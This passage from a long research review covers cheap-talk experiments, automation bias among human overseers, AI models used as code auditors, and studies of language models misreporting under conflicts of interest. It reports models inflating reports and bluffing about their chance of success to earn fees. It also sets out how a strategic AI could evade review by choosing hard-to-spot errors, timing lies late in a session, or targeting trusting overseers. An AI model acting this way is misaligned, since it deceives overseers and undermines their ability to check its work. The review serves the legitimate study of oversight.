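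Much of the truth-telling was profitable, or at least the senders thought so, because they could exploit literal-minded receivers without lying. When they saw Green, 53 percent said "either", 43 percent falsely said "Blue" and only 4 percent said "Green". "Either" was true but vague, and senders who said it had seen Green 92 percent of the time. A receiver who understood this would have chosen Y, but about half of those who heard "either" chose Z, the best response to its literal meaning and the choice that senders with Green wanted most.

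Two further checks support the same explanation. Before some rounds, senders learned that the receivers' results wouldn't count towards the receivers' pay, so a lie couldn't cost the receivers money. True messages were about as common in these rounds (79 percent) as in the others (81 percent). Each student also rolled two dice on the computer and reported the lower number for money, with no other player involved. Some gave up money to report honestly, but a student's honesty about the dice mostly didn't predict their honesty in the game.

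Lafky and colleagues conclude that strategic thinking is the main cause. Their evidence against a dislike of lying is good, but perhaps not as strong as the 95 and 6 percent figures suggest. Students who have to justify a plan to a teammate with the same financial stake will naturally write about money. The game also rewards honesty half the time, because a sender who sees Blue benefits from reporting it. Strategic thinking is harder to use as an explanation for the two of Cai and Wang's 32 students who kept telling the truth at such a cost. Blume and colleagues report an estimate by Wood in which both causes matter, but limited reasoning matters more.

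### Free text, practice and a second sender

Overcommunication might be an artefact of making people report in numbers. In Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, senders give vague reports such as "somewhere in the top half", which they can't easily do if they have to choose a number. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tested this with 74 people in Pittsburgh. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and the sender wanted an action 40 or 80 above the state. Some senders chose a number with a slider, and others typed whatever they liked.

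Minozzi and Woon expected free text to reduce overcommunication, but it increased it. The correlation between state and action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. Most of the benefit went to senders. With the larger bias, where theory allows only babbling, text raised senders' payoffs by $1.16 a round and receivers' by a statistically insignificant $0.14. The experiment had only six sessions, so these amounts are rough. But if numerical messages don't cause overcommunication, the result is more likely to apply to AI systems that report in prose.

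Practice has a limited effect. In Cai and Wang's largest session, people played 31 rounds with the same bias and learned the true state after each one, but showed no clear movement towards the equilibrium. The correlation between report and action was 0.50 in the first five rounds and 0.56 in the last six. In an earlier experiment that Cai and Wang cite, with 60 rounds and a public record of senders' past behaviour, senders became more guarded and receivers less gullible. Blume and colleagues note that even there, some receivers kept following recommendations that revealed the true state but no longer served the receivers' interests.

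Adding a second sender can help receivers learn the state. *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2011) describes an experiment in which the state had two parts and the payoffs gave each of two senders the same interests as the receiver on one part. Receivers identified the state significantly more often than with one sender. The benefit may not last if both senders report on the same single number. In one such experiment in the survey by Blume and colleagues, receivers did well at first by averaging the two reports, but the senders exaggerated more and more, and communication broke down.

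### Would the same trust be a mistake with an AI?

Some of this trust is sensible given how senders behave. In Lafky and colleagues' game, 93 percent of senders who saw Blue said "Blue", as did 43 percent of those who saw Green. If the colours are equally likely, a "Blue" message is true about 68 percent of the time. Believing it earns a receiver about 58 points on average, compared with 50 for ignoring it.

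But this advantage depends on how the senders behave. If all of them said "Blue" whatever they saw, the message would be true half the time, and believing it would earn only 45. In a market experiment that Blume and colleagues describe, for example, sellers made free claims about an asset's quality, and buyers often believed exaggerated claims and paid more than the asset was worth.

An AI might be more honest than the student senders, if its training has worked well, or much less honest. In Cai and Wang's game, a receiver who believed every report earned 13 points less than one who ignored them all. Against a sender who always said "9", the believer would earn 42 points less. Against a sender who added exactly 4 to the true number, up to the maximum, the difference would be only 9 points, because this sender expects to be believed and has no reason to exaggerate more. The believer would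 do slightly better than against the students, while the sender would earn about 91 points instead of the students' 37.

Few receivers in the experiment were fully credulous, but the best reply to them would still have earned a sender 50 points. The students gained less from misreporting than they could have, through honesty or poor reasoning. An AI that had learned how people respond to reports could gain more.

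Cai and Wang also checked whether receivers were simply deferring to someone who knew more. In one session, senders had a 10 percent chance of receiving a randomly drawn number instead of the true one. Receivers relied on the reports about as much as before. The change was mild, since senders still knew far more than receivers, but the result gives some reason to think people bring a general habit of trust to such games.

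That habit is also easier to correct in the laboratory than it would be in most workplaces. The students knew the sender's bias exactly and saw the truth after every round, whereas an engineer who oversees an AI agent may not know that it has a bias and may learn only occasionally whether a report was accurate. The students also met a mixture of honest and dishonest senders, so trust that was misplaced in one round could turn out to be justified in the next. Copies of a single AI system, however, are likely to share reporting habits, so an overseer who trusts one copy too much will probably trust them all too much, and so will other overseers who rely on that system.

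## How far do human overseers defer to AI?

Unlike the students in Cai and Wang's experiment, people who work with an AI system may not suspect that its interests differ from theirs. For about thirty years, researchers have studied how people in that position treat a machine's output. Their experiments come closest to measuring the credulous share α among real overseers and how often they check.

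### Errors of commission and omission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s, in research that began with aviation. It means using an automated cue as a substitute for looking carefully, and it can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as merging broken code because an AI agent reports that it works. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as overlooking a security hole that the agent's report doesn't mention.

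A credulous overseer who acts on a false report makes an error of commission. Errors of omission matter more when an AI's report is true but incomplete, for example when it lists the tests that passed but leaves out those that failed.

Early studies of automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated systems, used simple alarms and decision aids. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. In one study it cites, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those the chatbot suggested. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

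Automation bias is hard to measure, because someone who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues therefore proposed counting "negative consultations", in which bad advice changes a person's correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

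### Giving up a right answer

Rosbach and colleagues applied this measure to 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The AI was a working system that did very well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

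In 38 of the 560 AI-aided judgements, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. In another 29, an expert corrected a mistake after good advice from the AI. The AI also reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit.

The 7 percent figure understates how readily these experts gave way, because it is a share of all judgements, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. If, say, the expert was initially right and the AI wrong in a quarter of the judgements, then the experts gave way in 27 percent of those cases. But nobody repeated the task without the AI. Estimates by eye are unreliable, so some experts would probably have crossed the 25 percent threshold on a second attempt anyway.

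The experts had only ten seconds for half the images. There were 19 negative consultations with the time limit and 19 without it, but the wrong answers missed the truth by an average of 28 points under time pressure, compared with 19 points otherwise. That comparison rests on few cases, but across all their judgements, the experts also moved further towards the AI's estimates when they were under time pressure.

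*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were about the same age and had also attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their original answer.

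In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

Even these rates are probably too low for estimating α. Kahn and colleagues describe keeping only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they count 1,592 trials for the public, about as many as there were easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 percent ≈ 1,580), so they seem to include many trials where the AI agreed with the participant. Since there were only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead only people who had started with the right one. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, cadets who started with the right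 answer switched after wrong advice about 11 percent of the time, and members of the public about 35 percent. These figures are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training explains the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and people had become used to AI in that time.

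### Approving what the AI proposes

Pathologists and cadets both had to give their own answers before seeing the AI's. Overseers of AI agents usually start with the AI's proposal and may never form an independent view, which probably makes it easier to accept a mistake.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The relevant table was on the same screen. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, imitating errors that language models make. They scored each person on seven suggestions, four of which were wrong.

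Participants caught 82 percent of the errors in which a digit was wrong, about 77 percent of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31 percent of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so some of these misses may reflect the difficulty of the task instead of deference to the AI. The misses do show that people can look at a false report with the evidence beside it and still approve it.

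These participants had been asked to judge every suggestion, whereas developers who supervise a coding agent have other work to do, and the agent interrupts it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to run a command. That doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe, and the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents.

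Anthropic also tested this directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects, but knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. Still, it's hard to see how the testers could have missed most of the dangerous commands if they had read them.

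Some overseers skip this kind of review. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share exceeds 40 percent by the time users have completed 750 sessions. This could be sensible if they have learned from experience that the agent is reliable, but nobody is then approving the individual actions.

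### People also reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because a machine gave it. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still did better than humans. Kahn and colleagues cite a disastrous case from 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

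Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's, several times the rate of automation bias. But they count a trial as aversion whenever a participant received correct advice and didn't switch. If the trials include those in which the AI agreed with the participant, many of these people were already right and had no reason to switch, so the figures are probably much too high. The figures also don't show that people rejected the advice because it came from a machine, since both groups switched about as often after advice from an AI as after advice from a human analyst.

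Another way to detect aversion is to measure how far people move towards advice. The "weight of advice" is

(final answer − first answer)/(advice − first answer)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30 percent of the way towards outside advice on average, although moving halfway would usually have been rational. In studies of advice from algorithms, the figure was about 45 to 54 percent. The pathologists' final estimates likewise gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI and 0.55 to their own first estimate. So these people seem to discount machines less than they discount other people.

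An averse overseer is a less attractive target for an AI that exaggerates, but also loses useful information. Aversion in some overseers does not protect the others. If half of them ignore every report and half believe every report, their average weight of advice is 0.5, which looks reasonable, but the AI can still mislead the half who believe it.

### What decides between trust and distrust

How far people defer to AI depends partly on their confidence. In a 1992 study, Lee and Moray found that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. This fits the pathologists, who relied less on the AI if they had more experience or had been more confident in their unaided estimate. Those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more, perhaps because their confidence came from the AI.

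General attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Sceptics caught more errors than people who liked AI and automation, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. The sceptics were more accurate overall in this task, where more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. Their advantage could disappear with an AI that is right 95 percent of the time.

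Beck and colleagues also required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so they let more errors through but were no less accurate overall (68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others). The missed errors matter most when an AI benefits from approval. An overseer who must redo any work they reject has a reason to approve it even after noticing that something is wrong.

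Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy was in the top tenth, but this made no clear difference to how well they did. The bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it, and Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best. The result may therefore not be evidence of automation bias, even though a rational overseer would respond to higher stakes when the AI's error rate is fixed.

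Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Overseers could therefore be least prepared for an AI's first lie when it follows a long period of honesty. The first few interactions may matter less. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, although Bengio and colleagues write that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behavior.

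Overseers also respond to what they hear about a system. The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but it would be a weakness if an AI could make such claims about itself.

There is less evidence on accountability. Bengio and colleagues mention studies outside AI in which researchers proposed making people more accountable for their decisions as a remedy, but none of the experiments described above varied accountability.

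### When the overseer is another AI

Companies increasingly use one model to check the work of another, and the checker can also defer too much. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied language models that audit code for security flaws with the help of notes from an analysis tool. They used pairs of functions, one with a known flaw and the other with the flaw fixed. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. The models could have detected either kind of falsehood by reading the code.

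The model deepseek-chat found 75 percent of the flaws when it had true notes about the relevant operations, but 64 percent when it had false assurances about them. False alarms raised the share of fixed functions it correctly cleared from 67 percent with true notes to 79 percent, apparently because an alarm made it look for the check and find it.

Some models call nearly every function unsafe, which leaves little room for an alarm to change their verdict. To allow for this, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

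assurance shift = P("safe" | false assurance) − P("safe" | true notes)

alarm shift = P("unsafe" | false alarm) − P("unsafe" | true notes)

The researchers measured how far false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" on functions with flaws, and how far false alarms moved them towards "unsafe" on fixed functions. They then recorded a prediction that the shift from assurances would be larger, and tested it on seven models they hadn't used before. It was larger by an average of 16 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 24. False assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points *away* from "unsafe".

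The models seem able to detect false assurances but often don't check them. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed at least 28 percent of false assurances and 80 percent of false alarms. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim in a separate step, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms, and rejected only 2 percent of the true assurances.

This pattern is awkward for oversight because an AI seeking approval has reason to send only assurances, not alarms. At least one model didn't fit it: qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and false assurances didn't mislead it in the main set of functions, though they did in a later set. The eleven configurations came from four Chinese vendors, and nine ran without the step-by-step reasoning mode, which might make a model more careful. All eleven audited isolated functions, which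 is simpler than overseeing a whole project.

### From error rates to α

The share of people who would have been right alone but give way to a false report is a starting point for estimating α from such experiments, though it is not really an estimate of α itself. In the aircraft task, this share was roughly 11 percent for the cadets and 35 percent for the public. However, α describes how overseers treat a sender they know to be biased, and participants in these experiments had no reason to suspect the AI of such a bias. Without that suspicion, a strategic overseer would also follow advice from a source that seemed better informed.

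In a cleaner experiment, researchers would tell one group that the AI gains from higher estimates, tell another that it gains nothing, and show both the same reports. Strategic participants would discount the reports only in the first group, while credulous participants would respond the same way in both. Each participant would also have to make many decisions, because a deference rate of 35 percent could otherwise mean that 35 percent of people always defer or that everyone defers 35 percent of the time.

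The weight of advice gives a different translation, suited to overseers who form their own estimate and then move part of the way towards the AI's. Suppose their own estimates are right on average and they always give the report a weight w. Their average response is then

(1 − w)x + wm

and the AI gets what it wants on average, x + b, by reporting m = x + b/w. With the pathologists' weight of 0.44 and a bias of 0.1, it would add about 0.23 to each report. A lower weight makes the AI exaggerate more but doesn't reduce what it gains, as long as the weight stays fixed and the scale has room. The pathologists did give less weight to the AI when its predictions were worse, which suggests that their rule wasn't completely fixed. And no one told them that the AI was biased, so how they would have treated a biased one is unknown.

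### From error rates to checking

The tests of detection are easier to translate into the terms of the inspection game. An experiment that plants a false report measures the product cd, where c is the chance that the overseer checks the report and d is the chance that a check exposes the lie.

| Overseers | What the experiment measured | Rate | Nearest quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment | False suggestions caught, by type of error | 31–82% | d, if everyone really checked |
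| Testers hired by Anthropic | Dangerous commands refused | 13.6% | cd |
| The same testers after 50 or more requests | Dangerous commands refused | about 5% | cd |
| deepseek-chat, asked to check each claim | False assurances refuted | 76% | d |
| DeepSeek models during an ordinary audit | Answers that rejected a false assurance | 43–50% | cd |

In the example with a gain of 1 from an undetected lie and a loss of 4 from a detected one, lying was worthwhile if cd was below 20 percent. At Anthropic's average rate of 13.6 percent, the AI would gain an average of 0.864 − 0.544, or 0.32, per lie. At the 5 percent rate late in a long session, it would gain 0.75. To deter lying, the penalty would have to be more than 6 times the gain at the first rate and more than 19 times at the second. These calculations treat a refused command as a detected lie, but a developer who refuses a command might think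 the AI made a mistake and impose no penalty.

We can't work out how often overseers check (c) and how often a check reveals the problem (d) from a single catch rate. If everyone who reads a clearly dangerous command recognises it, the testers read about 14 percent of the requests. If the danger were as hard to spot as the rule-based errors in the emissions task, the same catch rate would mean they read 44 percent. The 97 percent approval rate doesn't show how often they checked either, because a careful overseer also approves safe commands. For the DeepSeek models, dividing the rejection rate by the refutation rate suggests that they check about 60 percent of false assurances, though the two rates come from different kinds of count.

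The detection rate d may also fall as people use AI for longer. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6 percent worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it.

### Accidental errors and chosen ones

None of these experiments involved an AI that chose its errors to gain from them. The pathologists' AI made unintentional mistakes, and in the other studies the researchers decided what would be false. A strategic AI could get more errors past people. In the emissions task, people caught an average of about 67 percent of errors across the four kinds, so about a third got through. A strategic AI would make only the kind that people caught 31 percent of the time, and more than two thirds of its errors would get through. It could also wait until late in a session to make its errors, or send its false reports to people who like AI.

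Suspicion could instead reduce deference. People who know that an AI may be trying to mislead them might check more often than participants who expected only ordinary mistakes, and they might react more strongly to a lie than to an error. If people abandon an algorithm after one honest mistake, as Dietvorst and colleagues found, then overseers who catch an AI lying could also reject many of its later reports.

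## Do AI models misreport when their incentives favour it?

Two studies from 2026 give language models a conflict of interest and compare the models' reports with what theory predicts. In one, the model does best by getting slightly more than the truth warrants, like the AI agent that does best with 0.1 more autonomy than its work merits. In the other, the model earns a fee whenever someone relies on it, so it always benefits from being trusted. The exaggeration was mild and predictable in the first study and much more harmful in the second.

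### The truth plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each prompt gave the state and the model's bias and payoff, and asked for one short message. The researchers used biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, with 200 states for each bias. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed accurate and honest communication. The researchers made 39,569 calls to the models, including those for follow-up tests.

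The models mostly reported the state plus their bias, x + b. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum. With no bias, the models reported the state exactly. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference, so models added their bias even when the prompt stressed honesty.

These reports convey far more information than the most informative equilibrium allows. In the table, 0 means the reports reveal nothing about the state, and 1 means they reveal which twentieth of the scale it lies in. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its replies.

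| Bias b | Information in equilibrium | Information the models conveyed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

The receiver was a statistical rule that the researchers fitted to the messages and the true states. It subtracted the bias and acted on roughly the true state, so the model's loss was about the square of the bias. Honest reports would have led to the same loss, so exaggerating neither helped nor hurt the models. At a bias of 0.12, their median loss was about 0.016, compared with 0.050 in equilibrium, because both sides benefit when the receiver has accurate information about the state.

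A strategic sender who expected the receiver to subtract b would add more than b. But each model sent its messages without seeing any response, so it could not learn that the exaggeration wasn't working.

### A good rule for credulous overseers

The theory implies that the models' rule is the best possible reply to a credulous overseer, who takes the report literally and so grants exactly x + b, or as near to it as the scale allows. In level-k terms, the models are one level above such an overseer. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did not test this case.

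The rule would also do well against a mixture of overseers. Suppose a share α are credulous and the rest know the model's habit and subtract b. On an unbounded scale, the model's expected loss is then

(1 − α)b²

In the single-overseer equilibrium, the model's loss was b²(1 − α)/α, which is higher than the loss from always adding b at any α below 1. With b = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the model would lose 0.009 by always adding b, 0.01 by always being honest, and 0.09 in equilibrium. A model that adds b out of habit avoids the extra inflation that the equilibrium sender can't credibly drop, but only if strategic overseers have seen enough of its reports to recognise the habit.

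Such a model would do better by misreporting than by being honest whenever any overseer is credulous, and its advantage, αb², would grow with α. The threshold of one half applies only to a sender that keeps exploiting whatever discount strategic overseers apply. This is an inference from a very simple game, and a model that gained experience with real overseers could abandon the habit.

It is also unclear whether the models' replies were attempts to mislead. The neutral and payoff-maximising prompts explained that the receiver would choose an action and that the model did best if the action was x + b, the state plus the bias. If the state was 0.4 and the bias 0.12, a reply of "0.52" could be a false statement about the state or a request for the action 0.52. A credulous overseer would respond to both the same way, but only the false statement is misreporting.

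### Models that can work out the equilibrium

The models might have avoided the equilibrium because they couldn't calculate it. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where their boundaries are. They then checked whether each message named one of the correct intervals, and whether the true state lay inside it.

The four models that reason before answering often named a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 percent. The four models without step-by-step reasoning almost never did. The formula for the boundaries is standard, so the successful models may have remembered it from their training data.

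In another test, the researchers told the models to use more intervals than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 often replied with only a label such as "Interval 9", so its earlier success may partly reflect a tendency to use whatever number of intervals the prompt requested.

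Knowing the number of intervals increased the models' losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. Vague reports lower a model's payoff when the receiver has already learned to interpret precise ones, so the models had no reason to be vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore conclude that the experiment doesn't show what the models would do if vague reports increased their payoff.

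The first version of the study's automated receiver mistakenly read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and put it on the same scale as reports such as 0.51. This made GPT-5.5's nearly perfect equilibrium reports at a bias of 0.01 look almost uninformative, with a score of 0.17 instead of 0.54. An overseer can therefore lose most of the information in a report by interpreting it with the wrong rule, even if the sender hides nothing.

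### Selling confidence

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports how likely it is to succeed at a task. The user can do the task alone, which always works and gives them a payoff of 0.50 after subtracting their effort. Or they can pay the agent 0.10 to attempt it, and receive 1 if it succeeds. Delegating is therefore better if the agent's chance of success is above 60 percent.

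The agent knows whether the task is easy, with an 85 percent chance of success, or hard, with a 15 percent chance, and it reports one of these two figures. An honest agent always reports the true figure, while a strategic agent reports whichever will earn it the most in fees. Able agents find 80 percent of tasks easy, while less able agents find only 20 percent easy. The user doesn't know which kind of agent they face, but updates their beliefs after each report. If they delegate the task, they also see whether the agent succeeds. The game lasts two rounds.

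Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. A strategic agent with a hard task can then report an 85 percent chance of success and collect the fee. If it fails, the user assumes it was unlucky, since honest agents with easy tasks also fail 15 percent of the time. The agent loses nothing by bluffing, so honesty is not an equilibrium. In the last round, the agent also has no future reputation to protect.

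Users may still delegate even when they know that strategic agents bluff. If half the agents are honest, half the tasks are easy, and strategic agents always report 85 percent, then two thirds of the high reports come from easy tasks. The average chance of success after a high report is about 62 percent, just enough to make delegation worthwhile.

How much the agent bluffs in the first round depends on what a failure would do to its reputation. Some agents are so well trusted that the user would delegate again even after a failure. They bluff on every hard task. Others would keep the user's trust after a success but not after a failure. If such an agent puts weight δ on the first fee and 1 − δ on the second, a bluff earns it δ now, but it has an 85 percent chance of failing and losing the second fee. It therefore bluffs on every hard task if

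δ > 0.85(1 − δ)

or if δ is above about 0.46. A third group would lose the user's trust whatever the result, because the high report itself makes the user suspicious. They bluff on every hard task only if the first fee matters more to them than the second.

An agent that cares more about the second fee bluffs only some of the time. If no agent bluffed, users would excuse every failure and an agent could bluff without risk, whereas a failure would end the relationship if every agent bluffed. In the main version of this equilibrium, the agent bluffs just often enough that a failure leaves the user undecided about whether to stay, and it bluffs more if the user trusts it more. Users forgive a more patient agent's failures more often, so its patience doesn't make it bluff less. Without that extra forgiveness, it would stop bluffing altogether, because it has more to lose from a failure.

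A user who takes reports at face value removes this restraint. They blame every failure on bad luck and delegate after every high report, whatever happened before, so a strategic agent does best to bluff on every hard task, however much it values the future. Unlike an AI that wants only a little extra autonomy, this agent can't get more autonomy than it wants, so credulity makes misreporting more profitable without any threshold.

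### A model that bluffs, but less than it could

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They stated the true chance of success in the prompt, so a false report couldn't come from misjudging it. They also told the model that it was a strategic agent of high ability, that its report didn't have to match the truth, and that it should maximise its fees. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the first fee to create 100 situations, and collected about 4,000 valid answers.

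The model reported 85 percent on 56 percent of the hard tasks and 98 percent of the easy ones. It bluffed on at least half the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 situations. With other versions of the prompt, it bluffed at rates of 62 to 86 percent in the same situations, so the headline figure of 56 percent is the lowest of the five that Arghal and colleagues report. Because the prompt came close to inviting false reports, these rates measure the model's willingness to misreport when it has permission, not its behavior in ordinary use.

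At the highest δ tested, theory predicts that the agent should bluff on every hard task, but the model bluffed on 72 percent of them. It seems to have done so because it misjudged the user. Before choosing a report, the model had to state the payoff it expected from each option. These figures imply that it put the chance of delegation after a high report at 68 percent when the user was certain to delegate. It also expected less than half of the second fee when its reputation was completely safe. When its estimated payoffs for the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher estimate 95 percent of the time.

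The model also bluffed more in situations where it considered delegation more likely, with a correlation of 0.63. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that the expectation caused the bluffing, because the model stated both in the same answer. The correlation also suggests that a model with a more accurate view of this user would bluff more. An AI that learned that its human overseers defer too readily would have still more reason to bluff.

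In a more realistic test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chance of being right. It answered each question once under a plain prompt and once as part of the game.

| | Plain prompt | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 19 points |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
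| Correct answers when confidence was at least 90% | 87% | 74% |

Most of the increase in overconfidence comes from additional wrong answers rather than higher stated confidence. Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain the additional wrong answers. In the game, the model's confidence was also only about half as useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is better evidence of strategic reporting.

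### What the bluffing costs

Arghal and colleagues calculate how much two kinds of user would lose from the measured bluffing. A naive user takes the reports at face value, while a sophisticated one knows how often strategic agents bluff and responds as well as possible. The benchmark is how much better off a user is when delegating to agents that are all honest than when doing every task alone.

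For example, in a one-round game where half the tasks are easy, honest reports gain the user 0.25 on each easy task, or 0.125 per task on average. If half the agents are strategic and bluff on 56 percent of hard tasks, the user delegates a hard task 14 percent of the time and loses 0.45 on each such task, which cancels about half the gain.

Knowing about the bluffing doesn't help the sophisticated user in this example. They can't tell which high reports are bluffs, and about 78 percent of high reports still come from easy tasks. The average chance of success after a high report is therefore 70 percent, so they should delegate just as the naive user does.

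Over both rounds and all the beliefs in the experiment, the naive user loses 68 percent of the gains from delegation. Of this loss, 71 percent arises because information is missing from the reports, so even a sophisticated user with accurate beliefs about the agents would lose about 48 percent of the gains. The share of the loss due to missing information is 59 percent when a tenth of agents are honest and 95 percent when nine tenths are, because with that many honest agents the user should nearly always act on a high report anyway.

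The 68 percent figure depends partly on assumptions. Arghal and colleagues measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second, where about two thirds of the loss occurs. They also applied the able agent's bluffing rate to less able agents, although the model bluffed less in a separate test when told that its ability was low. However, the naive user would have lost 85 percent of the gains under the version of the prompt that produced the most harmful reports.

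Suspicion can also leave a user worse off. If every agent is strategic, having an agent helps the naive user only when more than 64 percent of agents are able. Above 73 percent, the naive user also does better than a suspicious user, who knows exactly how the agents bluff but underestimates their ability. After a failure, or even an honest low report, the suspicious user may stop delegating to an agent that would have succeeded at most of its tasks. In one of the paper's examples, where all the agents are able, the naive user earns 0.61 in the second round and the suspicious user earns 0.58. An overseer therefore needs to know both how an AI misreports and how good it is.

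### Advice to real people

The receivers in both studies were formulas. Other researchers have tested how people respond to AI advisers with conflicting interests, but they usually instructed the AI to steer people.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, while others talked with one of five leading language models.

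| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Steering clearly benefited the sponsor. The warning reduced steering by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Hiding the intent made the steering harder to detect but also less effective, so an AI may have to give up some influence to avoid detection.

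The evidence that the readers lost anything is weaker. They could exchange their book for $1, and those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as the others. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so following the chatbot's advice may not have led to a worse book, and readers had little reason to resist it.

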